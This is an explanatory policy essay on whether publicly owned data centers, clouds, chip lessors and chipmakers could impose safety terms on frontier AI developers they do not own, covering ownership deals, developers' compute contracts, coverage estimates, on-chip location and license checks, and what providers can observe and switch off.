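# Could Publicly Owned Data Centers and Clouds Impose Safety Terms on AI Developers the Public Does Not Own?

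## What would a publicly owned compute provider be?

A publicly owned compute provider is a business that sells computing capacity and whose controlling owner is a state. The state usually holds it through a sovereign wealth fund, which invests a country's savings or resource income, or through another state-owned company. *Compute* is the processing power, mostly from specialized AI chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Training builds or changes a model by passing large amounts of data through it. Inference runs the model to produce output, such as the answer to a user's question. Both take many chips, and the heaviest users are frontier developers, the companies that train models that are among the most capable of their time.

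Several governments already own data centers, chips or cloud platforms, mostly for investment returns, industrial policy or science. A state that owns such assets could also sell capacity only to customers who accept a *safety term*, a contract clause that makes access to compute depend on how the customer develops, secures, tests or releases its models. The clause might require the customer to let outsiders test a new model before release, or to protect the model against theft. An unowned developer, meaning one in which the public owner has no stake or too small a stake to direct its conduct, might accept the term because it needs the compute.

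Governments can also provide compute without owning any. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, uses "public compute" for any initiative that spends government funds to give particular groups access to computing. Its examples include India's AI mission, which gives users vouchers for compute from commercial suppliers. A government can put conditions on a voucher, but a private company still owns the machines and writes the contract of sale. A sovereign fund, by contrast, may own a data center that rents to anyone at the market price. That data center is publicly owned even if its only public purpose is to earn a return. Its owner has a chance to set terms because it is the seller.

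### From a plot of land to a running model

A developer needs three layers of equipment to train a model. The *site layer* is the land, building, electricity supply and cooling. Power matters so much that the industry measures data centers in megawatts (MW) rather than floor space.

The *hardware layer* consists of servers, each holding several chips, and a fast network that lets thousands of servers work on one training run. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) reported that Humain, a Saudi state-controlled AI company, had expanded its purchases from the chip designer Nvidia to as much as 84 MW, or some 27,000 chips. That is about 3 kilowatts a chip, the draw of an electric kettle running continuously.

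The *platform layer* is the software through which customers use the machines. It includes basic software such as Nvidia's CUDA, which, as Davies and Vipra point out, everyone needs in order to use Nvidia's chips. Programs above that assign jobs to machines, store data and manage customers' accounts.

The three layers may belong to one company or to three different ones. A developer can therefore choose how much to buy, and the contract depends on that choice.

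| Contract | What the supplier provides | What the customer brings and controls |
|---|---|---|
| Ground lease | Land, sometimes with a grid connection | The building, the chips and all the software |
| Building lease | A data center, or space in one, with power and cooling | The chips, the network and all the software |
| Rental of whole machines | Working servers and the network between them | The operating system and everything that runs on it |
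| Managed cloud service | Machines, plus software that runs jobs, stores data and handles accounts | Its own code, data and models |

These categories overlap in practice, since a company that rents out machines will often add storage and job-scheduling software. Still, the further down the table a contract is, the more the customer depends on the supplier and the more the supplier can observe. A ground landlord knows little more than who the tenant is and how much power it draws, while the operator of a managed cloud handles the customer's jobs directly. A *self-hosted developer*, which trains and runs its models on chips it owns or controls, may not need a cloud provider but may still rent the building that houses its chips.

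A campus at Oxagon, in the Saudi development zone of Neom, shows how different companies can control different layers. Humain is developing it with DataVolt, a digital-infrastructure firm that will own and operate the site. Nebius, which sells AI cloud services, has signed a preliminary framework to take up to 50 MW of the first 100 MW, with capacity arriving in stages from the last quarter of 2027. If the deal goes through, an AI developer that rents from Nebius will have no contract with the campus. A safety term in the campus agreement would bind Nebius, but it would reach the developer only if it also required Nebius to include the same term in its customers' contracts. Lawyers call this a flow-down clause.

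Owning chips puts Humain closer to the user. EnterpriseAM reported that the Nvidia order includes a 50 MW block for an unnamed US client, or about 15,000 chips at the order's ratio of power to chips. Humain could negotiate terms directly with that client.

### Supplier and shareholder

A shareholder influences a company from the inside, through votes. With enough votes, it can elect the directors, who appoint and dismiss the managers. This influence covers everything the company does, in every country and on every machine, but it depends on the size of the stake. A fund with 3% of a developer's votes can attend shareholder meetings and ask questions, but the holders of the other 97% can outvote it.

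A supplier sets the terms on which it sells, even though it has no vote or board seat. Suppose the same fund controls a provider that supplies a quarter of the developer's compute. If the provider sells this capacity only to customers who submit new models to outside testing, the developer must agree or buy that compute elsewhere. A safety term would work like the acceptable-use policies already common in commercial cloud contracts, which forbid, for example, sending spam or attacking other networks, and let the provider suspend an account.

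A supplier's contract can cover the customer's whole business, for example by requiring the customer to test every frontier model wherever the customer trains it. Its formal reach can therefore match a shareholder's, but the supplier is less able to check compliance because it observes only its own machines, whereas a director can ask for internal documents. The supplier's main sanction is to stop selling to the customer.

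Another difference is that a shareholder keeps its votes for as long as it keeps its shares, while a supplier has the most leverage before it signs a contract. Once it has promised capacity for several years, it cannot add safety terms that it left out until the contract comes up for renewal.

These points follow from the ordinary workings of companies and contracts. They do not establish that any AI developer would give way.

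Public ownership can also be indirect. A sovereign fund does not normally sell compute itself, but owns shares in a company that signs the contracts with customers. To use that company's influence over a developer, the fund first needs enough influence over the company as a shareholder. A fund with a small stake in a data center company can do little more than make suggestions, much like a fund with a small stake in an AI developer.

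### What states already own

By that test, existing public holdings vary widely. Sovereign funds often invest alongside others and so share control with them. The law firm Morgan Lewis's *Sovereign Wealth Funds Expand Their Focus Across the Data Center Ecosystem* describes consortiums and "club deals" as particularly common, because they let several institutions share the capital and risk of a large project.

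**MGX (Abu Dhabi).** Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds, established MGX, an AI investment company, according to Bloomberg's *BlackRock’s GIP Buys Aligned Data Centers in $40 Billion Bet* (2025). On July 21, 2026, MGX and two partners finished buying all the equity in Dallas-based Aligned Data Centers at an enterprise value (which includes debt) of about $40 billion. Aligned Data Centers (2026) reported a portfolio of 51 campuses and more than 6.4 gigawatts (GW) of operating and planned capacity. The announcement does not give MGX's share of the equity.

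Aligned's holdings are in the site layer. It designs, builds and operates campuses for the largest cloud companies and for newer AI-cloud firms, according to Milbank (2026), a law firm that advised on the transaction. MGX is an investor, and Aligned is the operator. Aligned's managers stay in place, and the company promised in its announcement to maintain its "operational independence". The other buyers are Global Infrastructure Partners, which belongs to the asset manager BlackRock, and the AI Infrastructure Partnership, which MGX founded with BlackRock, Global Infrastructure Partners, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025). If MGX wanted Aligned to write safety terms into its leases, it would probably have to persuade these partners, including Microsoft, which sells cloud services itself.

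The **Kuwait Investment Authority**, Kuwait's sovereign fund, is an anchor investor in the AI Infrastructure Partnership, as is Singapore's state investor Temasek. CairoScene's *Kuwait Investment Authority to Acquire 80% Stake in xScale* (December 2026) reported that the fund was buying 80% of xScale from the Singaporean sovereign fund GIC. xScale is a group of data centers in Dublin, Frankfurt, London and Paris. The parties expect to close the deal in the first quarter of 2027 and have not disclosed the price.

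Equinix, a data center company, keeps the remaining 20% and will continue to run the buildings. GIC had the same arrangement, announcing when the venture began that Equinix would develop, operate and manage the sites. Kuwait's fund will therefore hold an 80% stake in sites that Equinix operates. An owner with a stake that large can ordinarily put strong pressure on its operator, but how much depends on which decisions the management agreement leaves to Equinix.

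The fund also has an interest in Helix Digital Infrastructure, which the investment firm KKR launched in June 2026 with more than $10 billion of committed capital. Kuwait's fund, Nvidia and the power company Vistra were founding investors, and the $10 billion is the total for all of them. Helix invests in and manages large data centers, power plants and fiber connections, according to Mehra's Reuters article, *Samsung, affiliates commit $1 billion to KKR-backed Helix Digital AI buildout*. Here too, the fund supplies money, and a company with several other backers manages the infrastructure.

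**Humain (Saudi Arabia).** Of the companies described here, Humain comes closest to a public owner that could write its own terms. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the Saudi sovereign fund, owns 51%, and the oil company Aramco owns 49% through a subsidiary. Aramco's deal closed on November 1, 2026, and involved about $2.6 billion in cash, according to the joint statement in Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). When PIF announced the preliminary terms in October 2025, it said it would keep the majority. Since the Saudi state also controls Aramco, no private shareholder could block the state's terms.

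Humain also works in all three layers. It develops data centers, buys chips, runs a cloud and trains its own models, including the Arabic language model ALLaM. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* quotes its chief executive, Tareq Amin, describing the business as "building and operating AI infrastructure at scale", and reports financing for two of the layers. One deal, worth up to 1.1 billion riyals, pays for chips that draw about 25 MW. The other, worth up to 1.4 billion riyals, pays for substations and grid connections that could eventually serve 1 GW. Humain does not own every layer at every site (DataVolt owns the Oxagon site, for example), and much of its capacity is still only planned. It aims for 3 GW by 2030, less than half of what Aligned already counts as operating or planned. Aligned is the largest of these holdings, but the state's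 say in it is diluted.

**EuroHPC (European Union).** The EU set up the European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking in 2018 as a public body to buy supercomputers, not to earn investment returns. It owns the machines or shares ownership with national partners. National supercomputing centers house and run them, so the hardware and its day-to-day operation are largely in public hands.

Davies and Vipra describe EuroHPC as shared infrastructure for researchers across national borders, and find that most public compute initiatives primarily serve researchers. Researchers generally apply for computing time on these systems instead of renting it, which makes it easy to attach conditions. Davies and Vipra recommend that governments explore conditions on access, but their reason is to stop private companies from capturing the value of public investment, not to improve safety.

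### When a sale gives influence

For a safety term to change what an unowned developer does, three conditions must hold together.

For safety terms to work, the developer must need the compute. A developer that owns enough chips, or can rent equal capacity without such terms, will refuse them and lose little. EuroHPC's machines are under public control, but that gives no hold over frontier developers that do not depend on them. This condition largely determines *coverage*, the share of frontier AI development that takes place on compute subject to the public owner's safety terms.

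The owner must be able to check whether developers comply with its terms. A developer gives up nothing by making promises about testing or security if nobody can verify them, and a cloud operator is much better placed to verify them than the owner of a building.

The owner must also be willing to enforce the terms, which ultimately means refusing or cutting off a paying customer. These companies' commercial purpose discourages that. EnterpriseAM reported that Humain plans to use customer contracts to attract debt and outside equity so that it can rely less on its shareholders' money. If Humain turned away a customer, it would lose some of that financing, and a developer would know this when negotiating.

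## Which AI developers rent their computing, and which own it?

Of the five US developers with the most compute, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, rent nearly all of it. The other three mainly use chips owned by them or a parent company. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use their parents' data centers, and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of the rocket company SpaceX) owns most of what it uses. A safety term in a rental contract could therefore apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, but it would not constrain Google, which can train a model without renting chips.

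How much AI computing public data centers and clouds could set terms on depends on how it is split between developers that rent and developers that own. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, has the best public figures. It estimates how much computing each of the five developers had at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference combined. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s, a common data center chip, that would match the peak speed of a developer's whole mix of chips.

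| Developer | Median estimate, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Whose chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Cloud providers' |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Cloud providers' |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly Meta's |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own |

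The medians add up to about 6.1 million, of which the two renters had 48%. That share could be as low as 30% if the renters were at the bottom of their ranges and the other three at the top, or as high as 64% in the reverse case. Both extremes are unlikely, because every error would have to push the share in the same direction. Developers rarely disclose their chips, so Epoch AI estimates them from electrical capacity and spending (*AI Chip Users*, 2026). OpenAI's figure is the most reliable of the five because the company has published its capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

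Compute is also an imperfect measure of AI development. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving users, and only the research half produces new models.

### Who owns the rented chips

Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Everyone else, including Chinese companies, smaller clouds and any state-controlled provider, owned the remaining 29%. Unless a public owner buys a stake in one of the five, it has to build its share within that 29%.

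Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits chips to the company that controls them, without applying a strict legal test, and notes that outside investors may own part of the equipment through a joint venture. A sovereign fund's minority share would be counted in its partner's total, which is reasonable enough for measuring control but hides some public money.

The ranking of single sites looks similar. In Epoch AI's mid-2026 list, the largest known AI data center by power was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which serves Anthropic, was second, followed by Oracle's Abilene campus, which serves OpenAI, and Meta's Prometheus. No state controls any of these owners. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers only an estimated 44% of global AI compute.

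Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the five frontier developers together used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and other workloads. A public owner could therefore hold a large share of the world's chips while supplying little computing for frontier training, or hold a modest share and rent all of it to one frontier developer.

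### The contracts, developer by developer

Anthropic's supply contracts are the best documented because the company has filed a prospectus with the US securities regulator for a planned public share sale. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists the deals and their terms. An amended filing raised one of the largest deals. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives new minimums of $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft.

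OpenAI has no public filing. The most complete count of its contracts is AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a newsletter's tally of suppliers' filings and company announcements. It counts each contract at its full face value, even when that is an upper limit the customer may never reach.

Much less is public about developers elsewhere. Mistral, the leading French developer, has used both private and public machines. When it released its first model in 2023, it thanked the operators of Leonardo, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Italy, and the US cloud company CoreWeave. In June 2025 it announced its own cloud platform with Nvidia. Epoch does not break down Chinese ownership by developer. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, runs one of China's largest clouds. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that had already bought chips. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*, a 2024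 paper by DeepSeek engineers, describes a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100s, a generation older than the H100.

| Developer | Owned or rented | Main suppliers | Size and length of contracts | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nearly all rented | Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave, Cerebras | About $300 billion with Oracle; $250 billion with Microsoft; $42.4 billion with CoreWeave and Cerebras together | AIStockWire, November 2026 |
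| Anthropic | Nearly all rented or leased | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Broadcom | At least $121.3 billion with Google and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, both to 2033; at least $110 billion with Amazon to 2036; up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI to 2029; $161.2 billion in five-year Broadcom leases | Tom's Hardware and Sean, October and November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Owned by its parent | Google, which designs its own chips | No outside contract for most of it; Google also rents some capacity from SpaceX | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
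| Meta | Mostly owned, partly rented | Meta, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave | $65.2 billion in signed contracts | AIStockWire, November 2026 |
| SpaceXAI | Mostly owned | Its own Colossus sites | Mainly a seller: see Anthropic | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| Mistral | Partly its own | Nvidia as chip supplier | 18,000 Nvidia chips in the first phase; length not public | Mistral and Nvidia, June 2025 |
| Alibaba | Owned | Its own cloud | Not public | Company structure, 2026 |
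| DeepSeek | At least partly owned | Its own cluster | 10,000 Nvidia A100s | DeepSeek, 2024 |

Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion in all, whether or not it uses the capacity. It can leave those contracts early only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach, or, in Microsoft's case, does not deliver certain portions. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reported that Anthropic had $900.9 billion in total purchase commitments and leases, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 and much of the rest spread as far as 2045.

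Anthropic has already committed most of its demand for rented computing to contracts that run into the 2030s, so a public owner entering the market now would have only limited openings. Either side can end Anthropic's agreement with SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice once its initial periods end, in January and March 2027. The short notice gives SpaceXAI a chance to reopen the terms, but it also lets Anthropic leave quickly. It is unclear whether OpenAI has more or less room to leave its contracts, because AIStockWire found no published cancellation terms for $688 billion of the $730.4 billion total.

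### A coverage calculation

A rough estimate of coverage needs two numbers:

coverage = share of frontier compute that developers rent × public owner's share of the rented part

Suppose that developers rent 60% of frontier compute and that the public owner supplies a quarter of the rented part, all of it under safety terms. The terms then cover 0.60 × 0.25 = 15% of frontier compute. These figures and the variations on them below are illustrative.

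| Illustrative case | Rented share | Public owner's share of the rented part | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Rented share at Epoch's median for the five US developers | 48% | 25% | 12% |
| Owner buys a supplier with another 20% of the rented part | 60% | 45% | 27% |
| Same purchase, but half the supplier's capacity stays under old contracts | 60% | 35% effective | 21% |
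| Owner controls every supplier | 60% | 100% | 60% |

Buying a large supplier raises coverage faster than anything else the owner can do, because the supplier's customers come with its machines. The gain may be delayed, as the fourth row shows, because the new owner also inherits the supplier's contracts and has to wait for them to come up for renewal. The last row gives the highest coverage the owner could reach through the rental market.

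Even the modest starting case, 15 percent of the five developers' compute, would have taken about 0.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At OpenAI's ratio of power to computing, that needs roughly a gigawatt, about twelve times the 84 MW of chips that Humain has ordered from Nvidia. The requirement also grows. OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, so a provider that added no capacity would have lost two-thirds of its share of OpenAI's supply each year.

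The formula also treats each developer as if it sat wholly inside or outside the owner's terms, and a developer with several suppliers sits partly in both. The deals that Tom's Hardware lists for Anthropic come to between $782 billion and $807 billion. Two of its suppliers are smaller cloud companies of the kind a sovereign fund might plausibly buy: Nscale, at up to $44.6 billion, and Lambda, at about $41.3 billion. A fund that bought both would supply around 11% of the total by value. (The total mixes minimums, maximums and estimates, so the percentage is only a guide.)

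Anthropic would decide what to run on that 11%. It has built software that distributes its work among different chips and cloud providers (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers took up to 27% of Anthropic's spending on compute in the first half of 2026, with training, research and internal use taking most of the rest. Anthropic could therefore use the 11% entirely to answer customers' questions and train every new model on other suppliers' machines. Safety terms would then cover 11% of its chips but none of its training.

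A clause that binds the customer's whole business would not close this gap in practice, because the public owner could not check the other suppliers' machines. The significance of a coverage figure depends on which part of the developer's work runs on the public machines.

### When renters take control of the machines

The division between renting and owning is also becoming less clear. Anthropic's large cloud suppliers, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, compete with it, and the company warned in its prospectus that they might put their own needs first. Forlini describes Anthropic's response, a program called Anthropic Direct, in which partners will find the land and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic will lease compute from them. The company expects the program to take a growing share of its investment.

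Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes who owns the chips and buildings in an early part of this buildout. AI XPV Platform, a company created for this deal, borrows from investors, buys racks of Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The loan is worth up to $34.5 billion and pays for more than a gigawatt of chips. Five separate projects have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers, which the cloud company Fluidstack will rent and sublease to Anthropic.

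Anthropic owns none of this, yet it gains much of an owner's independence because it doesn't depend on a competing cloud company for access to the chips. For a safety term, who controls the machines matters more than who owns them. OpenAI may be heading the same way. In August 2026 it leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). That is more than five times all the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. It also still buys ready-made capacity, including 457 MW of dedicated chips at the cloud company TensorWave under a six-year deal, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews (*OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*).

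If a third of the rented 60% moved to machines that developers control themselves, the starting case would drop from 15% to 10%, even if the public owner kept all its servers. Some compute is moving in the opposite direction, because a developer that runs its own machines can also rent them to other developers. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, SpaceX told investors that it trains its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2 and rents capacity to Anthropic both there and at the older Colossus site.

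Google, Meta and SpaceXAI can run their own computers, but they need land, electricity and chips, and a public owner might hold some of those.

### Public land and power

Public bodies already supply electricity to some developers that own their computing. SpaceXAI's Memphis site gets its power from the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, which buys it from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned corporation. The authority's board approved a 150 MW supply for the site in November 2024. Utilities routinely attach conditions to loads of that size, such as requiring the customer to cut consumption when the grid is short of power.

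A condition on how a customer tests its AI models would be new for an electricity supplier and is at most a proposal. The US government has come closer to this with land, in a 2025 order that set safety terms for leasing federal land to AI data centers.

The case for attaching safety terms to sites is that good sites are scarce. Epoch points out that an empty field is no substitute for a site with a large grid connection, finished permits and a construction pipeline. A public body that controls such a site has something even Google may want. But a landlord bargains only at long intervals. At Lake Mariner, one of the five projects that will house Anthropic's chips, Fluidstack's first lease lasts ten years and has two five-year extensions. A safety term written in 2026 would still have to make sense for the models of 2036.

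Developers can also generate their own power. Observer cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic committed $3.4 billion to gas-fired generators in September 2026, though Reuters could not independently verify the report. SpaceXAI has run gas turbines in Memphis. Developers that generate their own power still need land and permits, but a utility has less leverage to set terms for them on anything besides electricity.

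### Chips on lease

A company that sells a chip loses most of its control over it. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that a company cannot use patent law to enforce restrictions on a product after selling it, whatever conditions it attached to the sale. The seller can still sue a buyer who breaks a contract, but a later owner may never have signed one. A company that leases out a chip still owns it, can write conditions into the lease, and can negotiate new terms when the lease ends.

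Large-scale chip leasing already exists, and AI XPV Platform is the clearest case. Its lease to Anthropic is meant to pay off a loan. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, the chip company that supports most of the debt, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. A proposal for a public lessor could build on this arrangement by treating failure to test a dangerous model as a default, much like a missed payment.

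Lenders would probably resist, because each added ground for ending the lease is another way for the payments to stop. The existing deal gives some idea of how they price risk. Investors accepted 5.75% on a $24 billion portion that Broadcom supports and that ranks ahead of other debt, but demanded 8.5% on a $4.5 billion portion with neither protection. Each additional percentage point on a $34.5 billion loan costs $345 million a year. A sovereign fund could avoid the problem by buying the racks with its own money, at up to $35 billion for roughly a gigawatt.

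Taking back leased racks from a customer's building is also slow, and the customer could keep training in the meantime. The larger weakness is that leasing appeals to developers that lack the cash to buy. Google designs its own chips, and both Google and Meta can pay for data centers out of advertising profits. A public leasing company might still be able to impose terms on Anthropic or OpenAI as they leave the cloud, but it would have little to offer Google and Meta, the two developers that are hardest to impose terms on now.

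### A chipmaker with the state as shareholder

Nearly every AI developer needs chips, so a state that could direct a leading chipmaker would have influence over more developers than any provider of rented computing. The US government became a large shareholder in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, when it agreed to buy 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9% stake, using $8.9 billion it had already awarded the company through grants and a defense program.

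According to Intel's announcement of the deal, the government's stake is passive, with no board seat and no other governance or information rights. The government also agreed to vote with Intel's board on matters that need shareholder approval, with limited exceptions. A five-year warrant lets it buy another 5% at $20 a share, but only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies.

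None of these rights lets the government set terms for Intel's customers. The government has promised to vote with Intel's board, so it cannot use its votes to push a sales policy on the board. It also gave up some control in the deal. The earlier grant contract was a better way to impose terms than the shares in this case, but the deal removed the clawback and profit-sharing provisions attached to $2.2 billion in those grants.

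Intel would also be the wrong company for the purpose. Epoch's ownership data counts chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. Intel makes general-purpose processors that sit beside AI chips in many servers, but its own AI chips have a very small share of the market. Taiwan's National Development Fund, a state fund, has a more strategic holding, with about 6% of TSMC and a seat on its board. TSMC manufactures chips for Nvidia, AMD and Google. But the fund would still have to persuade other directors, and TSMC's customers are chip designers, several contracts removed from a developer's training run.

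The distance between chipmakers and AI developers is a problem for any condition on the sale of chips. Epoch notes that the immediate customers of a company like Nvidia can be server assemblers, which sell on to a cloud provider or an AI developer. Each sale would need its own flow-down clause.

Chipmakers do have one direct way to impose terms on users, through software licenses. Around the end of 2017, Nvidia changed the license for the drivers of its GeForce gaming chips so that customers could no longer use them in data centers, except for blockchain processing. Nvidia did this to protect sales of its more expensive chips, but the condition applied to later users of a chip as well as its first buyer. A safety condition in the license for Nvidia's data center software would work the same way, though so far this is only an idea. No state has a controlling stake in Nvidia, so a government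 would have to obtain such a clause by law or persuasion. In August 2025, the US sought a share of the revenue from Nvidia's and AMD's sales to China by using its power over export licenses, which did not require owning shares in either company.

### Checks inside the chip

If chips could report their location or stop working without permission, enforcement would not depend on the goodwill of whoever holds them. Location checks are the more advanced of these two methods. A server sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within a 10-millisecond round trip can be no more than 1,000 kilometers away. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area further.

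Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software to check a chip's location, which customers can choose to install. The company says the software only reads data and cannot switch a chip off. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make location checks compulsory for chips subject to export controls, with the aim of preventing smuggling. Location checks do not show a public owner what a chip is being used to train.

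Usage limits would affect safety more directly, but they are still at the research stage. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed a secure module on the chip that could enforce such limits. In one version, the chip slows down or stops when its digitally signed license expires, unless the issuer renews it. They found that much of the necessary technology was already in chips on the market, but was not secure enough to stop an owner with physical access from defeating it.

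The ability to shut off chips makes a license useful, but it also makes buyers wary. Nvidia has publicly rejected kill switches as a security hazard, since whoever stole the signing keys could disable a country's data centers. Chips sold before the rule would escape it, but their share of the world's AI compute could shrink quickly. That compute tripled in 2025, and if it kept growing at that rate, the older chips would make up a third of the total after one year and a ninth after two.

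Google would remain a difficult case because it designs the chips it trains on and would have to build the limit into its own product. It would probably do so only if the law required it. A public lessor could supply developers with chips that check for a license, and keep the keys itself. It could then end a lease by declining to renew the license, without collecting the racks, which would remove one of the main weaknesses of leasing. No lessor is known to do this today.

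## What can the owner of a data center or cloud see and stop?

A compute provider's billing records show who a customer is, how many chips it used and for how long. With some extra technical data, the provider can usually tell whether the customer was training a model or running one. These records do not show what the model can do. What the provider can see and stop also depends on which layer it owns.

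### The landlord of a site

A data center's landlord knows who signed the lease and how much power the tenant reserved. If it also supplies the electricity, it has meter readings, which show a distinctive pattern during training. In a large training run, thousands of chips each process a share of the data, pause to exchange results, and start the next round together. Large clusters may shed 80–95% of their load in fractions of a second, and such drops recur every few seconds, according to *EasyRider* (2026), an engineering paper on smoothing them out.

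Power use during training looks steady over hours and days. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the power problems that AI causes, describes thousands of chips running at or near full power for several days to several months. Power use during inference depends on how many people are using the service, so it is smoother and follows the time of day, according to a comparison in *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026).

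A landlord could tell a training site from one that mostly answers users' questions by its power swings, but only with a fast enough meter. A meter that records an average every 15 minutes would miss swings that last seconds. Grid operators have faster instruments, and *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) proposes looking for training in the readings they already collect.

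The evidence for this is still thin. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) searches a facility's power draw for the repeating pattern that training produces, but its results come from a synthetic model. It proposes measuring real training on many chips with an external meter as the next step. The method also can't determine the size of a training run, and it would detect fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) even if the lease allowed it.

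To learn more, a landlord would have to enter the building and inspect someone else's equipment. It can stop a tenant by ending the lease or, if it controls the supply, by cutting power to a whole hall or building, but it can't stop one job and let the next one run. MGX's stake in Aligned and the stake Kuwait's fund is buying in xScale are both at this layer.

### Whole machines and managed platforms

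A company that rents out whole machines can see much more. Because it charges for the chips, it knows which ones the customer ordered, how they are networked and how long the customer kept them. It can also measure the power each machine draws and the traffic between machines. The customer installs and runs all the software, so the company has difficulty collecting readings from inside the machine, such as how hard each chip is working. But it controls the network and can disconnect one machine or all of them.

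The operator of a managed platform has this information as well as records of the customer's jobs, user accounts and the amount of data stored. The operator could often read the data too, but cloud contracts generally forbid this unless the operator needs access to keep the service running or the law requires it.

In 2025 Microsoft cut off some of a customer's cloud services without reading the customer's data. In August, the Guardian reported allegations that a unit of the Israeli military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store phone calls intercepted through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms prohibit that use. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told employees that the company had looked only at its own business records, including financial statements and internal messages, and never at the customer's content. The records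 showed how much Azure storage Israel's ministry of defense was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services. Microsoft then disabled specific subscriptions and left others running.

Smith, Microsoft's president, also credited the Guardian's sources with information that the company could not have obtained without breaking its privacy commitments. The data had apparently gone by the time Microsoft acted. The unit seems to have moved it out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's report and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud, according to the Guardian reporting reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. The case involved storage and AI services, not model training, but an AI developer could likewise copy a finished model to another supplier.

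| | Landlord of a site | Company that rents out whole machines | Operator of a managed platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows from ordinary business | The tenant, its reserved power and, if the landlord supplies electricity, its power draw | The customer, the chips and hours it bought, the power each machine draws, and network traffic | All of that, plus user accounts, job records, chip activity and the volume of stored data |
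| Could learn only by intruding | Anything that runs on the tenant's equipment | Code, training data, models, and most readings from inside the machines | The content of code, data, models and users' conversations |
| Can switch off | Power to a hall or building; in time, the lease | Single machines, network links or the whole account | Single services or jobs, access to stored data, or the whole account |

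### Four jobs for a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of what providers could do with this position. It proposes that governments use private compute providers as intermediaries in regulating frontier AI, much as they already use banks to fight money laundering, and it gives providers four roles.

As a *securer*, the provider protects the customer's models and data from theft. It guards the building, keeps the machines' basic software up to date and runs firewalls, while the customer is responsible for its own staff and code. Heim and colleagues judge that this division of work, done well, stops most opportunistic attackers but is almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers.

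A *record keeper* stores data on who used how much compute and when, as most providers already do. The provider need not act on the records right away, since much of their value comes after an accident or a crime, when investigators want to know who trained or ran the system responsible.

In the more active *verifier* role, the provider checks what customers have told it about their identity, the kind of work they do or the size of a training run, and questions them if their account doesn't fit the data.

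As an *enforcer*, the provider restricts customers who break the rules. It can close an account, stop a single job, reduce the number of chips available or charge a penalty. Heim and colleagues separate this role from verification because the grounds for acting may come from elsewhere, such as a law enforcement agency. Microsoft, for example, acted partly on information from a newspaper.

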